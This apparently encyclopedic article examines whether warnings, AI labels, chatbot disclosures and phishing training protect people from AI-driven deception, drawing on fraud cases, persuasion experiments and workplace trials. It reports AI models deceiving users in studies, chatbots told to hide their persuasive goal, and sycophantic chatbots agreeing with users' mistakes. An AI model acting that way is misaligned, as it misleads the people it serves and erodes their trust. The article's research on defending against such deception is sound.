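# Whether user warnings and AI content labels protect people from persuasive machine deception

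## What warnings and labels are meant to do

User warnings and AI content labels are notices that governments, online platforms and employers use to alert people to possible deception by artificial intelligence (AI). Some are part of a training course, while others appear on a screen just before a risky click, beside a picture or video, or at the start of a chatbot conversation. They leave the deceptive material in place and depend on people responding to it differently. Spam filters, takedowns and prosecutions instead act on the message or its sender.

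In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people accused of using AI to impersonate company executives and lawyers. According to the indictment, as ABC News reported in *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the scheme followed a fixed sequence. An email that appeared to come from the chief executive asked a company's accounting department for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The caller then referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who gave instructions to wire the money. Prosecutors put the theft at about $129 million and say the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. Extradition requests for all three were pending when the US Department of Justice published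 *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026).

An employee in one of those accounting departments could have received a warning at several points. The employer could have run a course on cloned voices the year before. The email program could have placed a banner reading "This message came from outside the company" above the first message. The bank's payment page could have held up the transfer with the question "Has someone told you to keep this payment secret?" Whether any of these would have stopped the transfer depends on how each kind of notice affects behaviour and how long the effect lasts. There is also the question of whether such notices protect people or mainly make them responsible for protecting themselves.

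### Four kinds of measure

Training comes earliest, often months before any real attack. Employers teach staff to recognise phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. Many also send staff harmless imitations as a test. An employee who clicks the link may land on a page that begins "This was a simulated attack" and then points out the odd sender address and the invented deadline. Showing this lesson right after the mistake is called embedded training. A phishing course is a generic warning, which makes people aware of a kind of deception without pointing to a specific item. Employees have to remember the lesson later and apply it to messages that nobody has flagged.

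Warnings shown at the moment of danger rely less on memory. When a browser, email program or payment service classifies a page, message or transfer as suspicious, it warns the person about to open or approve it. The mildest version is a coloured strip above an email, and the most forceful is an interstitial, a full-screen warning that the person must dismiss before continuing. An interstitial might have the heading "This site may be trying to steal your password", a large button leading back to safety and a small link for continuing. These warnings are specific, meaning they concern the item in front of the person. They can appear only where software has detected the danger, and it may detect nothing suspicious in a convincing phone call.

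An AI label is a visible mark showing that someone made or altered a text, image, audio clip or video with AI. The European Commission provides an official badge with the words "AI generated". Platforms learn where to put labels from the uploader's own declaration or from a provenance signal, which is metadata or an invisible watermark that records how a file was made. Uploaders often declare nothing. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of that year's US ads did not disclose the use of AI, and they attribute the gap to a patchwork of state laws. Viewers cannot rely on chatbots to identify AI content either. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, in which most chatbots failed to identify AI-made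 images, audio or video, even their own. A label shows how an item was produced but not whether it is true, so a charity's AI-drawn poster and a forged confession can carry the same badge.

Chatbot disclosures come in two forms, identity and intent, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) built a screen for each in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Their identity disclosure, which tells people they are dealing with an AI, began with a card that carried the Commission's badge and introduced the conversation partner as a chatbot, not a person. A banner during the chat repeated that "you are chatting with an AI chatbot". Their intent disclosure used the same card and added a highlighted box that opened "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The text below the box gave the policy position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its actual instructions,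 including the order to conceal its goal. European Union law has required identity disclosure since 2 August 2026 but does not require intent disclosure.

Labels and disclosures depend heavily on the honesty of whoever deploys the system. Fraudsters who imitate a chief executive on a video call have no reason to label the call as AI-generated. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr concede that intent disclosures have a similar problem, since they can mislead if the deployer misreports the purpose. They argue for making these disclosures binding and open to audit.

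### Deception about the speaker, the facts and the purpose

"Persuasive machine deception" takes many forms, of which fraud messages are the most familiar. In *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (September 2026), Fadilpašić reported that a bank chairman had believed he was talking to a lawyer, in a scam that cost the bank nearly €100 million. The term also covers fake recordings, above all deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (eNCA, 2026) describes an ad in the 2026 US midterm campaign that showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Another form is political persuasion that hides who is behind it. Ahmed recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names. A flattering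 chatbot can also mislead its users without anyone else plotting to deceive them. It praises them and agrees with their mistakes, which leaves them more confident in a false belief.

In these cases, people can hold false beliefs about who is speaking, what is true or what the speaker wants. Employees who took the cloned voice for their chief executive were wrong about the speaker. Viewers of the Senate ad could know which campaign paid for it and still believe in a scene that never took place. Readers of the invented reporters were wrong about all three.

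A notice can correct only the mistake it addresses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to, and 98 to 99 percent answered that it was an AI chatbot, including in the group that saw no label. Almost nobody, then, needed the identity disclosure. But the unlabelled group did not know that the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds. Users of flattering chatbots are in a similar position, since they usually know they are talking to a machine.

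People can also mistake genuine content for fake. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters who see many AI-made ads will start to doubt real footage too. A warning that made people distrust everything would worsen this problem, so a fair test must also measure how people react to authentic material.

### How persuasive current AI is

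The matter has become pressing because chatbots are good at changing minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults took part in studies with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Their answers were then compared with those of a control group, meaning participants who go through a comparable procedure without the thing being tested. The results are in percentage points, the difference between two values on a 0-to-100 scale, so a rise from 50 to 60 is ten points.

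Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points more than in the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o had an effect 41 percent larger than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversational effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their statements less accurate.

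AI can also be more persuasive than human debaters. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal data about the participant. When GPT-4 with this data and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. It is doubtful that the data contributed much, because *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the finding that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it. Hackenburg and colleagues had likewise found that tailoring added less than half a point on average.

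*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception more directly. Participants took a quiz for money while a partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either a person, who earned a bonus for success, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When the aim was to mislead, people followed Claude 45.7 percent of the time and human partners 35.4 percent. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2 percent of answers right, against 55.1 percent for those whom Claude was misleading. Everyone had received a generic warning that the partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", so the experiment cannot show whether accuracy would have fallen further without one. Participants did learn something from experience, as their compliance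 with Claude dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent after they had confidently seen through one of its wrong answers.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, whom they paid to prepare. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers in a separate study. It also raised more than three times as much in real donations as canvassers from the same firm. The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

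The participants were paid volunteers who stayed in conversation for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a real target can close the window. The effect also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people surveyed again five to ten months later. Still, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Measures that rely on the audience's vigilance, such as a notice that merely urges people to look out for falsehoods, therefore depend on a skill that these participants did not have.

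### What the studies measure

Researchers who test a warning or label can record its success at several stages. The accounting department shows how they differ.

| Outcome | Typical measure | The employee who receives the false request |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Recall of the notice afterwards | Sees the banner above the email |
| Believing the warning | Acceptance of what the notice states | Accepts that the email came from outside |
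| Opinion of the source | Ratings of trust, warmth or honesty | Thinks less of the caller |
| Belief in the content | Agreement with a claim, or change in attitude | Doubts that the confidential transaction exists |
| Action | Clicks, typed passwords, payments, donations | Does not send the money |

Only the last two rows describe resistance to influence, and a notice can achieve the effects in the rows above without producing it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8 percent of those who received the identity disclosure recalled it correctly, but their attitudes still moved by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 in the control group. Recall is also a rough measure, since 29.5 percent of the control group remembered a label they had never seen.

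People may believe a label and still find the content just as persuasive. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) summarises a survey experiment in which about 1,500 Americans read an AI-written policy argument. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The labels changed who people thought had written the argument, but did not significantly change their support for the policy, their judgements of the argument's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

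People can think less of a source and still be influenced by it. Participants who saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot about five points colder than those who saw only the identity disclosure, but the chatbot still shifted their attitudes by 6.3 points. This was roughly half the shift in the control group, a reduction of 6.77 points after statistical adjustment. Researchers compare results across different scales using an effect size (d), the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The standard deviation here was about 27 points, so the reduction has a d of 0.25, a little above the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small.

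What people believe does not always determine what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the 2026 study, cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations did less to move people to political action. In an office, an employee may suspect a caller posing as the chief executive but pay anyway, because refusing a chief executive can have consequences. A colleague who believes the caller may be unable to pay because the bank requires a second signature. Phishing trials usually record clicks and typed passwords, whereas many label experiments record ratings on a scale, so a course that reduces clicks and a label that lowers ratings have not been shown to have the same effect.

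## How a warning could work, and how it could fail

Psychologists and consumer researchers studied warnings about persuasion for decades before chatbots could argue a case. Their theories differ on why people resist persuasion, and therefore on which notices will help.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), an influential account from consumer research, describes how people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and how they use this knowledge to cope with persuasion. The idea has since spread to advertising research and many other fields, as Isaac and Calder (2025) recount in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*.

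A shopper trying on a coat may enjoy a sales assistant's compliment, then remember that the assistant works on commission. The compliment now looks like a sales tactic. The shopper may discount it, think of reasons not to buy, or like the assistant less. But people can recognise a tactic and still accept the offer, so the shopper may buy the coat anyway because it fits.

On this account, a notice helps only if it gives people knowledge they lack. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use this reasoning to explain why their identity disclosure had no effect on people who already knew they were talking to an AI. Similarly, a banner saying that an email came from outside the company informs an employee who thinks the chief executive wrote it, but adds nothing to a regular supplier's invoice, which the employee already expects to come from outside.

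### Pushing back against pressure

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance explains resistance to persuasion by motivation rather than knowledge. According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, the theory assumes that people innately desire autonomy. When they sense a threat to their freedom to hold an opinion, change it or stay uncommitted, they try to restore that freedom. A notice that a message aims to change their minds should therefore provoke resistance even before they hear an argument.

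Warnings can also put pressure on people. A screen that reads "You must not open this page" gives a more obvious order than the page behind it, so people may resent the warning rather than the page. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines the results of 33 studies. Language that threatened people's freedom produced more reactance than milder language (a correlation of 0.20), but whether a message stressed gains or losses made no significant difference. Anger and negative thoughts were associated with less persuasion (correlations of −0.23 and −0.18). These correlations are weak, so a commanding tone should make a warning somewhat less effective without cancelling its effect.

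Anger helps to tell the two theories apart, because reactance involves it and recognition does not require it. Participants who saw the intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and reported more counterarguing. Their anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale. This fits persuasion knowledge better than reactance. However, the researchers measured these reactions after the change in attitudes, so the results cannot show that recognition caused the resistance.

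### What forewarning experiments found

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments that warned people about an argument against their existing views. The warning generally increased resistance among people who then heard the argument. An earlier synthesis of 12 such experiments, cited in the paper, found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.18.

After a warning but before the argument, people kept their opinions when the issue had immediate consequences for them, but moved towards the persuader's position on topics that involved them less. Wood and Quinn think the warning made the people who shifted fear looking gullible, and that agreeing early reduced the fear. The shift was shallow, since people in some experiments returned to their original opinion when the researchers cancelled the message. Researchers who measure attitudes straight after a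 warning could therefore mistake this temporary agreement for a lasting failure of the warning.

A warning may create resistance by prompting people to think of counterarguments, which takes time and concentration, or by provoking reactance, which requires hardly any thought about the topic. A fraudulent caller who demands payment within ten minutes can weaken a warning that relies on counterarguments, because the employee has no time to think. But if the warning works through reactance, the same demand could make the employee more resistant.

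These experiments are an imperfect guide to deception by AI. Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the expected message, so their results do not cover a training course taken a year earlier. The messages also contradicted the audience's beliefs. An employee has no prior opinion to defend about a secret transaction, and a flattering chatbot agrees with its user, so resistance that comes from defending one's own views may be weaker in both cases.

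### Influence that survives a warning

People often keep relying on information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, gave students a fictitious report about a minibus accident. The report first described the passengers as elderly, then retracted this detail. Students could still use it when answering questions, for example by citing old age to explain why the passengers were hard to get out.

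Some students had read a warning beforehand. A general reminder that reporters do not always check their facts did not make the retraction more effective, but a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect, with examples, reduced reliance on the false detail. Combining this explanation with a plausible alternative to the withdrawn detail reduced that reliance further, though some remained.

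People may keep relying on a false detail after it is corrected because they build a mental picture of an event and are reluctant to remove a piece that would leave a gap. Or they may remember both the false detail and the correction, but recall the false detail more easily. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested these ideas with 435 people, who read a fictitious report about a waterworks that had shut down after fish died. The report accused a company of dumping chemicals and then retracted the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned how credible the source was just before reading the statement, and others only after reading it.

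Credibility mattered only when participants knew about it in advance. A credible accuser then strengthened the lasting belief in the accusation, and a credible retractor weakened it. Participants who learned about credibility later did so well before the final questions, but it did not change their answers. This supports the idea that people form a mental picture that is hard to revise, although Hey and colleagues also report results that this idea cannot explain alone. If AI labels work in the same way, a label at the end of a video comes too late. Participants who did not yet know the accuser's credibility agreed with the accusation about as much as those who had been promised a credible journalist, which suggests that people trust by default.

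A warning may also fail because it gives people facts while the influence works through their feelings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in it, but participants felt about as understood and cared for as without a warning, and they remained about as convinced that they had been in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may work through this feeling of being understood, but they did not test this directly.

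Brain recordings give mixed evidence on whether labels can change an emotional response. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-made faces with correct, incorrect or no labels. The labels drew early attention, but a later brain signal associated with emotional engagement did not change. In an earlier experiment that Mitrevska and colleagues review, the usual emotional response to a smile largely disappeared from early brain signals when viewers believed the smile was fake, but the response to angry faces showed no such change.

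People may also accept that a warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them, which is known as the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as another possible reason why their warnings failed. The effect should weaken generic warnings most. An employee can agree that "many people fall for cloned voices" and still feel safe, but "this caller's number is not the chief executive's" is harder to dismiss because it is about the call they are on. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label might give users a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

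Warnings can also fail through habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a warning they see again and again. An employee who receives 40 external emails a day, each with the same banner, sees it 8,800 times in 220 working days. Nearly all of those emails are harmless, so ignoring the banner becomes a sensible habit, even though the same banner appears above fraudulent ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose participants had only one conversation, acknowledge that the effect of their intent disclosure may weaken with repeated exposure.

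### How much harm a notice can prevent

A simple product shows how these problems combine:

share of harm prevented = coverage × share who notice × share of influence removed among those who notice

Coverage is the share of deceptive items that carry a notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that coverage is 50 percent, that 60 percent of viewers notice the warning, and that noticing it halves the item's influence on them. Notices would then prevent 15 percent of the total influence (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15) and leave 85 percent.

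The result cannot exceed the smallest of the three factors. If coverage is one half, a notice would prevent only half of the harm even if everyone saw it and it removed all influence. Habituation mainly reduces the share of people who see the notice, while the third-person effect and continued influence reduce how much influence it removes.

Experiments usually show the notice to everyone in the treated group, so coverage is 1. Their average result includes participants who overlooked the notice, so it already combines the other two factors. If only half of all persuasive chatbots displayed the intent disclosure that cut persuasion roughly in half, and everything else stayed the same, the disclosure would prevent about a quarter of the influence.

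The formula assumes that harm falls in proportion to influence. This is reasonable for small shifts in opinion across a large population, but less so for a bank transfer, where an employee who is half as convinced may still send the full amount. The formula also assumes that items with and without notices are equally harmful. If honest advertisers label their work and fraudsters do not, notices could cover 50 percent of items but almost none of the serious harm.

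Notices can also change how people react to items without them. If the unlabelled half in the example became 10 percent more influential, the harm would rise by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the net benefit would fall from 15 to 10 percent.

### Why unlabelled items gain credibility

When some items carry labels, unlabelled items gain credibility, a side effect that Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named in *The Implied Truth Effect*. A missing label could mean that nobody has checked the item, or that someone has checked it and found nothing wrong.

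Imagine a feed of 1,000 items, of which 300 are fake. The platform labels a third of the fakes and never labels a genuine item by mistake. That leaves 900 unlabelled items, 200 of them fake, so the chance that an unlabelled item is fake is 200/900, or about 22 percent. In general, if a share p of all items is fake and the platform labels a share c of the fakes, the unlabelled fakes make up p(1 − c) of the feed and all unlabelled items make up 1 − pc. Dividing one by the other gives:

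chance that an unlabelled item is fake = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Without labels, the chance that an item was fake would have been 30 percent, so viewers are right to trust unlabelled items slightly more. The danger is that they overestimate how many fakes the platform labels. A viewer who wrongly believes that it labels 90 percent of them would expect only 30 fakes among 730 unlabelled items, a chance of about 4 percent, which is less than a fifth of the true figure.

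Some people do make this kind of mistake. When Pennycook and colleagues asked participants about headlines without a warning, 21.5 percent said fact-checkers had checked and verified them. In the researchers' mathematical model, which also allows for errors by fact-checkers, belief still falls for labelled headlines and rises for unlabelled ones.

Explaining the rule does not remove the effect. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines and that those found to be true would stay unlabelled. Each participant in this group saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, with a "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false ones. Only 4 of the 20 unlabelled headlines were false, so the chance that an unlabelled headline was false fell from 50 to 20 percent. Participants therefore had good reason to trust unlabelled headlines more, but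 they also trusted the four false ones more.

Labelling genuine items as well solves the problem in theory. If a platform labels the same share of genuine items as of fakes, the unlabelled items contain the same proportion of fakes as the whole feed, so a missing label carries no information. Another group in the experiment saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines, which left four true and four false headlines without a stamp. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

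AI labels complicate the calculation because they mark how an item was made. Viewers may become more confident that an unlabelled photograph came from a camera, and may then also believe a false caption beneath it. The formula also leaves out mistaken labels, which viewers can rarely detect. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that people who cannot tell a real face from an AI-made one have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. They see a case for labelling human-made content as well as AI content.

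### Predictions that evidence can test

A notice may fail because people overlooked it, already knew what it said, read it too late or assumed it was meant for others. To find out which, researchers can vary the content, timing and frequency of notices, and measure what people do as well as what they think of the source.

| Idea | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
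| Persuasion knowledge | Notices with new information reduce influence more than notices of known facts | Telling people what they already know protects them equally well |
| Reactance | Warnings about persuasion make people angrier at the persuader, and commanding warnings provoke defiance | People resist without anger, and commands work as well as neutral wording |
| Continued influence | A notice before the content works better than one after it, and some influence remains | Timing makes no difference, or a notice removes all influence |
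| Influence through feeling understood | Users trust a flattering chatbot less after a factual warning but follow it as much as before | The warning changes their decisions while they feel equally understood |
| Third-person effect | People see others as more at risk than themselves, and generic warnings work less well than specific ones | People apply generic warnings to themselves just as readily |
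| Habituation | The same notice loses its effect as people see it repeatedly | The hundredth notice works as well as the first |
| Implied truth | Unlabelled items gain credibility, most of all among people who overestimate coverage | Labels on some items leave belief in the others unchanged |

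## Workplace trials of phishing training

Phishing training is easier to test under realistic conditions than most warnings, because many employers already send their staff simulated attacks and record who falls for them. The standard measure is the failure rate, the share of recipients who click the link or take another unsafe action, such as typing a password. If the rate drops after a course, the course may have worked, or the later message may have been less tempting. To tell which, researchers need a control group that gets the same messages without the training.

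### A trial with 19,500 hospital staff

The most detailed of these trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated attacks from 2023, in which the provider sent more than 19,500 employees one email a month. The trial used ten emails, each with a different lure, or story meant to get the reader to act. Some lures were about a problem with the employee's account, and others were about a new dress code or vacation policy. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test.

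The provider randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked a lure saw an ordinary error page that did not mention phishing. The other four groups received embedded training. Two saw a static page of advice, and two worked through an exercise with questions. In each pair, one group got general tips and the other got an explanation of the warning signs in the email that had just fooled them. Subsets of every group received the lures in different orders, so a month with an especially tempting email affected trained and untrained staff alike.

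On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025) gives this result as 2 percent, rounded. Training lowered the odds of failing (the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing) by 9.5 percent after adjustment for the lure, the month and earlier failures. The trial was so large that even this small difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

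The choice of lure affected click rates far more than training did. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 percent for one about the vacation policy. Training made a clear difference on some lures but almost none on others, including the most successful one.

| Lure | Failure rate without training | Failure rates in the four trained groups |
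|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Embedded training also reaches few people at a time, because only those who fail a test see the lesson. About 10 percent of employees failed in the first month, but by the eighth month 56 percent had failed at least once. Hundreds had passed seven tests before failing the last. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that an employee does not need training.

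Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found that people who had completed it in the past month failed about as often as people who were overdue. Because all employees had to take the course, the comparison cannot show how staff who had never taken it would have done. But if the course taught a skill that fades within months, as earlier research suggests, people who had taken it recently should have done better.

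Employees usually spent little time on the embedded lessons. Depending on the format, they closed the page immediately in 37 to 51 percent of sessions. More than half of all sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed the lesson in 24 percent. People seeing a lesson for the first time completed it about as rarely as those who had seen one before, so fatigue does not seem to be the reason.

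Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than colleagues who received one but did not finish it. This is the trial's most encouraging result, but it is hard to interpret because the provider assigned the lessons at random, while employees chose whether to finish them. Conscientious people are more likely to finish a lesson and probably also more likely to check links, so the gap could appear even if the lesson taught nothing.

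Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed a static lesson showed no such advantage, although conscientious people should finish those as well. This is some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped. However, employees could complete a static lesson by clicking a button at the bottom of the page, whereas the interactive lesson required an answer to every question. Fewer people finished it, so those who did may have been unusually careful. The researchers leave open whether the lesson or the kind of people who finished it explains the advantage. They could find out by randomly selecting some employees and requiring them to finish the interactive lesson.

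### Lessons that backfired and reminders that worked

An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), found that embedded training could do harm. It took place at a company with more than 56,000 employees in areas such as logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, more than 14,700 of them received eight simulated phishing emails each. If they fell for an email by entering a password or enabling a malicious attachment, half of the participants saw a training page, which they didn't have to read. The other half saw no training page.

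The half of employees who received training took dangerous actions 2,730 times, 27 percent more than the 2,155 times in the half without it. They also clicked more often, and more of them clicked on at least two emails (801 people against 647). The company had assigned the groups at random, so differences in character or job are unlikely to explain these results.

The training may have backfired because some employees mistook the training page for a security system that had just blocked a real attack. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation remains a guess.

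The same research group later tried to find out which part of embedded training is effective. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company active in Switzerland. Some of those who failed saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. Employees in a control group never learned that they had failed.

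The threat worked at least as well as the training. Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9 percent of the control group (about ten people) entered a password in all three tests, compared with 0.7 percent of those who received only training (one person) and 1.5 percent of those who received only the threat (two people). With numbers this small, the difference between training and threat means little. Clicks were more common, and the threat reduced repeated clicking compared with the control group, while training alone had no significant effect.

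Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works mainly as a reminder that phishing exists. In interviews with 25 employees, nearly all who had seen the training page said they had not read it, often because they lacked time. The few who had read it felt they already knew the advice, though they had fallen for all three emails. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, since these employees knew the warning signs but were not thinking about phishing when they opened their email.

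The trial could not test a reminder alone, because every reminder came with either a lesson or a threat. It tested two popular ways of improving training. Sending the lesson the next morning, when employees might have more time, worked about as well as showing it immediately. Making the lesson compulsory for people who had failed twice did not measurably improve results.

Timing may explain why this trial found a benefit when the earlier one found harm. This trial sent its three emails within six weeks, so employees could still remember a reminder when the next test came. The earlier trial spread eight emails over 15 months, leaving longer gaps in which employees could stop paying attention.

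### Training before the test

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested courses that employees had to complete before receiving a simulated attack. At a US financial technology firm, 6,023 people watched videos and took a quiz, and 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails. Another 462 took no course until the trial ended. Within three months, each person received one simulated phishing email.

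Neither course reduced clicks. The click rate was 10.6 percent after the videos, 10.4 percent after the videos and exercises, and 9.8 percent without training. The practical exercises brought no visible benefit when everyone in the group had to do them, although they had looked promising in the hospital trial. The difficulty of the email again had a larger effect, with click rates rising from 7.0 percent for easy emails to 15.0 percent for hard ones. Security staff had rated difficulty on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on how many warning signs each email contained and how well it fitted the recipient's work.

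The trial had only 462 untrained employees, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the difference between trained and untrained staff is nearly three percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with a reduction of 1.7 points, as at the hospital, but hardly with a large one. Trained staff did seem to do relatively better on hard lures than on easy ones, but this pattern depends on dividing the small control group into three, and Rozema and Davis treat it as marginal.

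### Are repeat clickers forming a habit?

Employers often send people who repeatedly fail phishing tests to further training, on the assumption that they have a bad habit. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption using 192,840 records of individual employees' responses to simulated phishing emails at a large research university. The records cover 19,341 employees and 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not clicked.

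That gap could arise without any habit. Suppose 100 people in a workforce of 1,000 have hectic jobs and click on half of all lures, the other 900 click on one in ten, and nobody's behavior changes between tests. In the first test, 50 of the hectic group and 90 of the rest click, 140 in all. In the second, 25 of those 50 and 9 of those 90 click again, which is 24 percent of the first test's clickers. Only about 12 percent of the 860 people who passed the first test click in the second, because fewer of them have hectic jobs.

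Hydari and colleagues used statistical models to separate the two explanations. Without adjustment for personal differences, clicking on one email appeared to raise the chance of clicking on the next by 11.6 percentage points. The effect shrank to 1.4 points in a model that accounted for lasting differences between employees, using information such as their job and their response to the first email. It was 7.1 points in a model that also corrected for how a person's history affects whether they click and therefore whether they see a training page. The researchers treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the plausible limits. If the lower estimate is right, stable differences between people account for 85 to 90 percent of the apparent habit.

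Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study cannot show whether the page was better than no training. But if the lesson had outweighed any habit of clicking, a click should have made the next one less likely, and both estimates suggest it made the next one more likely. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were also slightly more likely to click again than those who closed it quickly. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is safe, a effect similar to the false sense of security in the 2022 trial.

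Pages that combined an emotional or intuitive appeal with clear instructions for reporting phishing seemed to work better, and the added risk of another click almost disappeared after people saw them. However, the university did not assign pages at random, and each page belonged to a particular campaign, so other differences between campaigns may explain the result.

If most repeat clickers have a lasting vulnerability, another short lesson is unlikely to change much. Hydari and colleagues suggest protecting them with technical safeguards or changes to how they work.

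### Studies that report large reductions

Other research has found much more encouraging results. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year, which the researchers attribute to the training.

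But everyone was in the programme, so there was no control group, and the emails changed from month to month. Failure rates for individual emails ranged from 0 to 36 percent, so a different mix of emails alone could have halved the overall rate. The lowest monthly figure, 2.8 percent, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of those who failed once did not fail again. This does not necessarily mean they learned anything, because failures were rare, at 5.1 percent of all emails. Someone with a constant 5.1 percent failure rate would have a 77 percent chance of passing five more tests (0.949⁵ ≈ 0.77). New employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. Training may have protected their colleagues, or the newcomers may not yet have known what a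 normal company email looked like.

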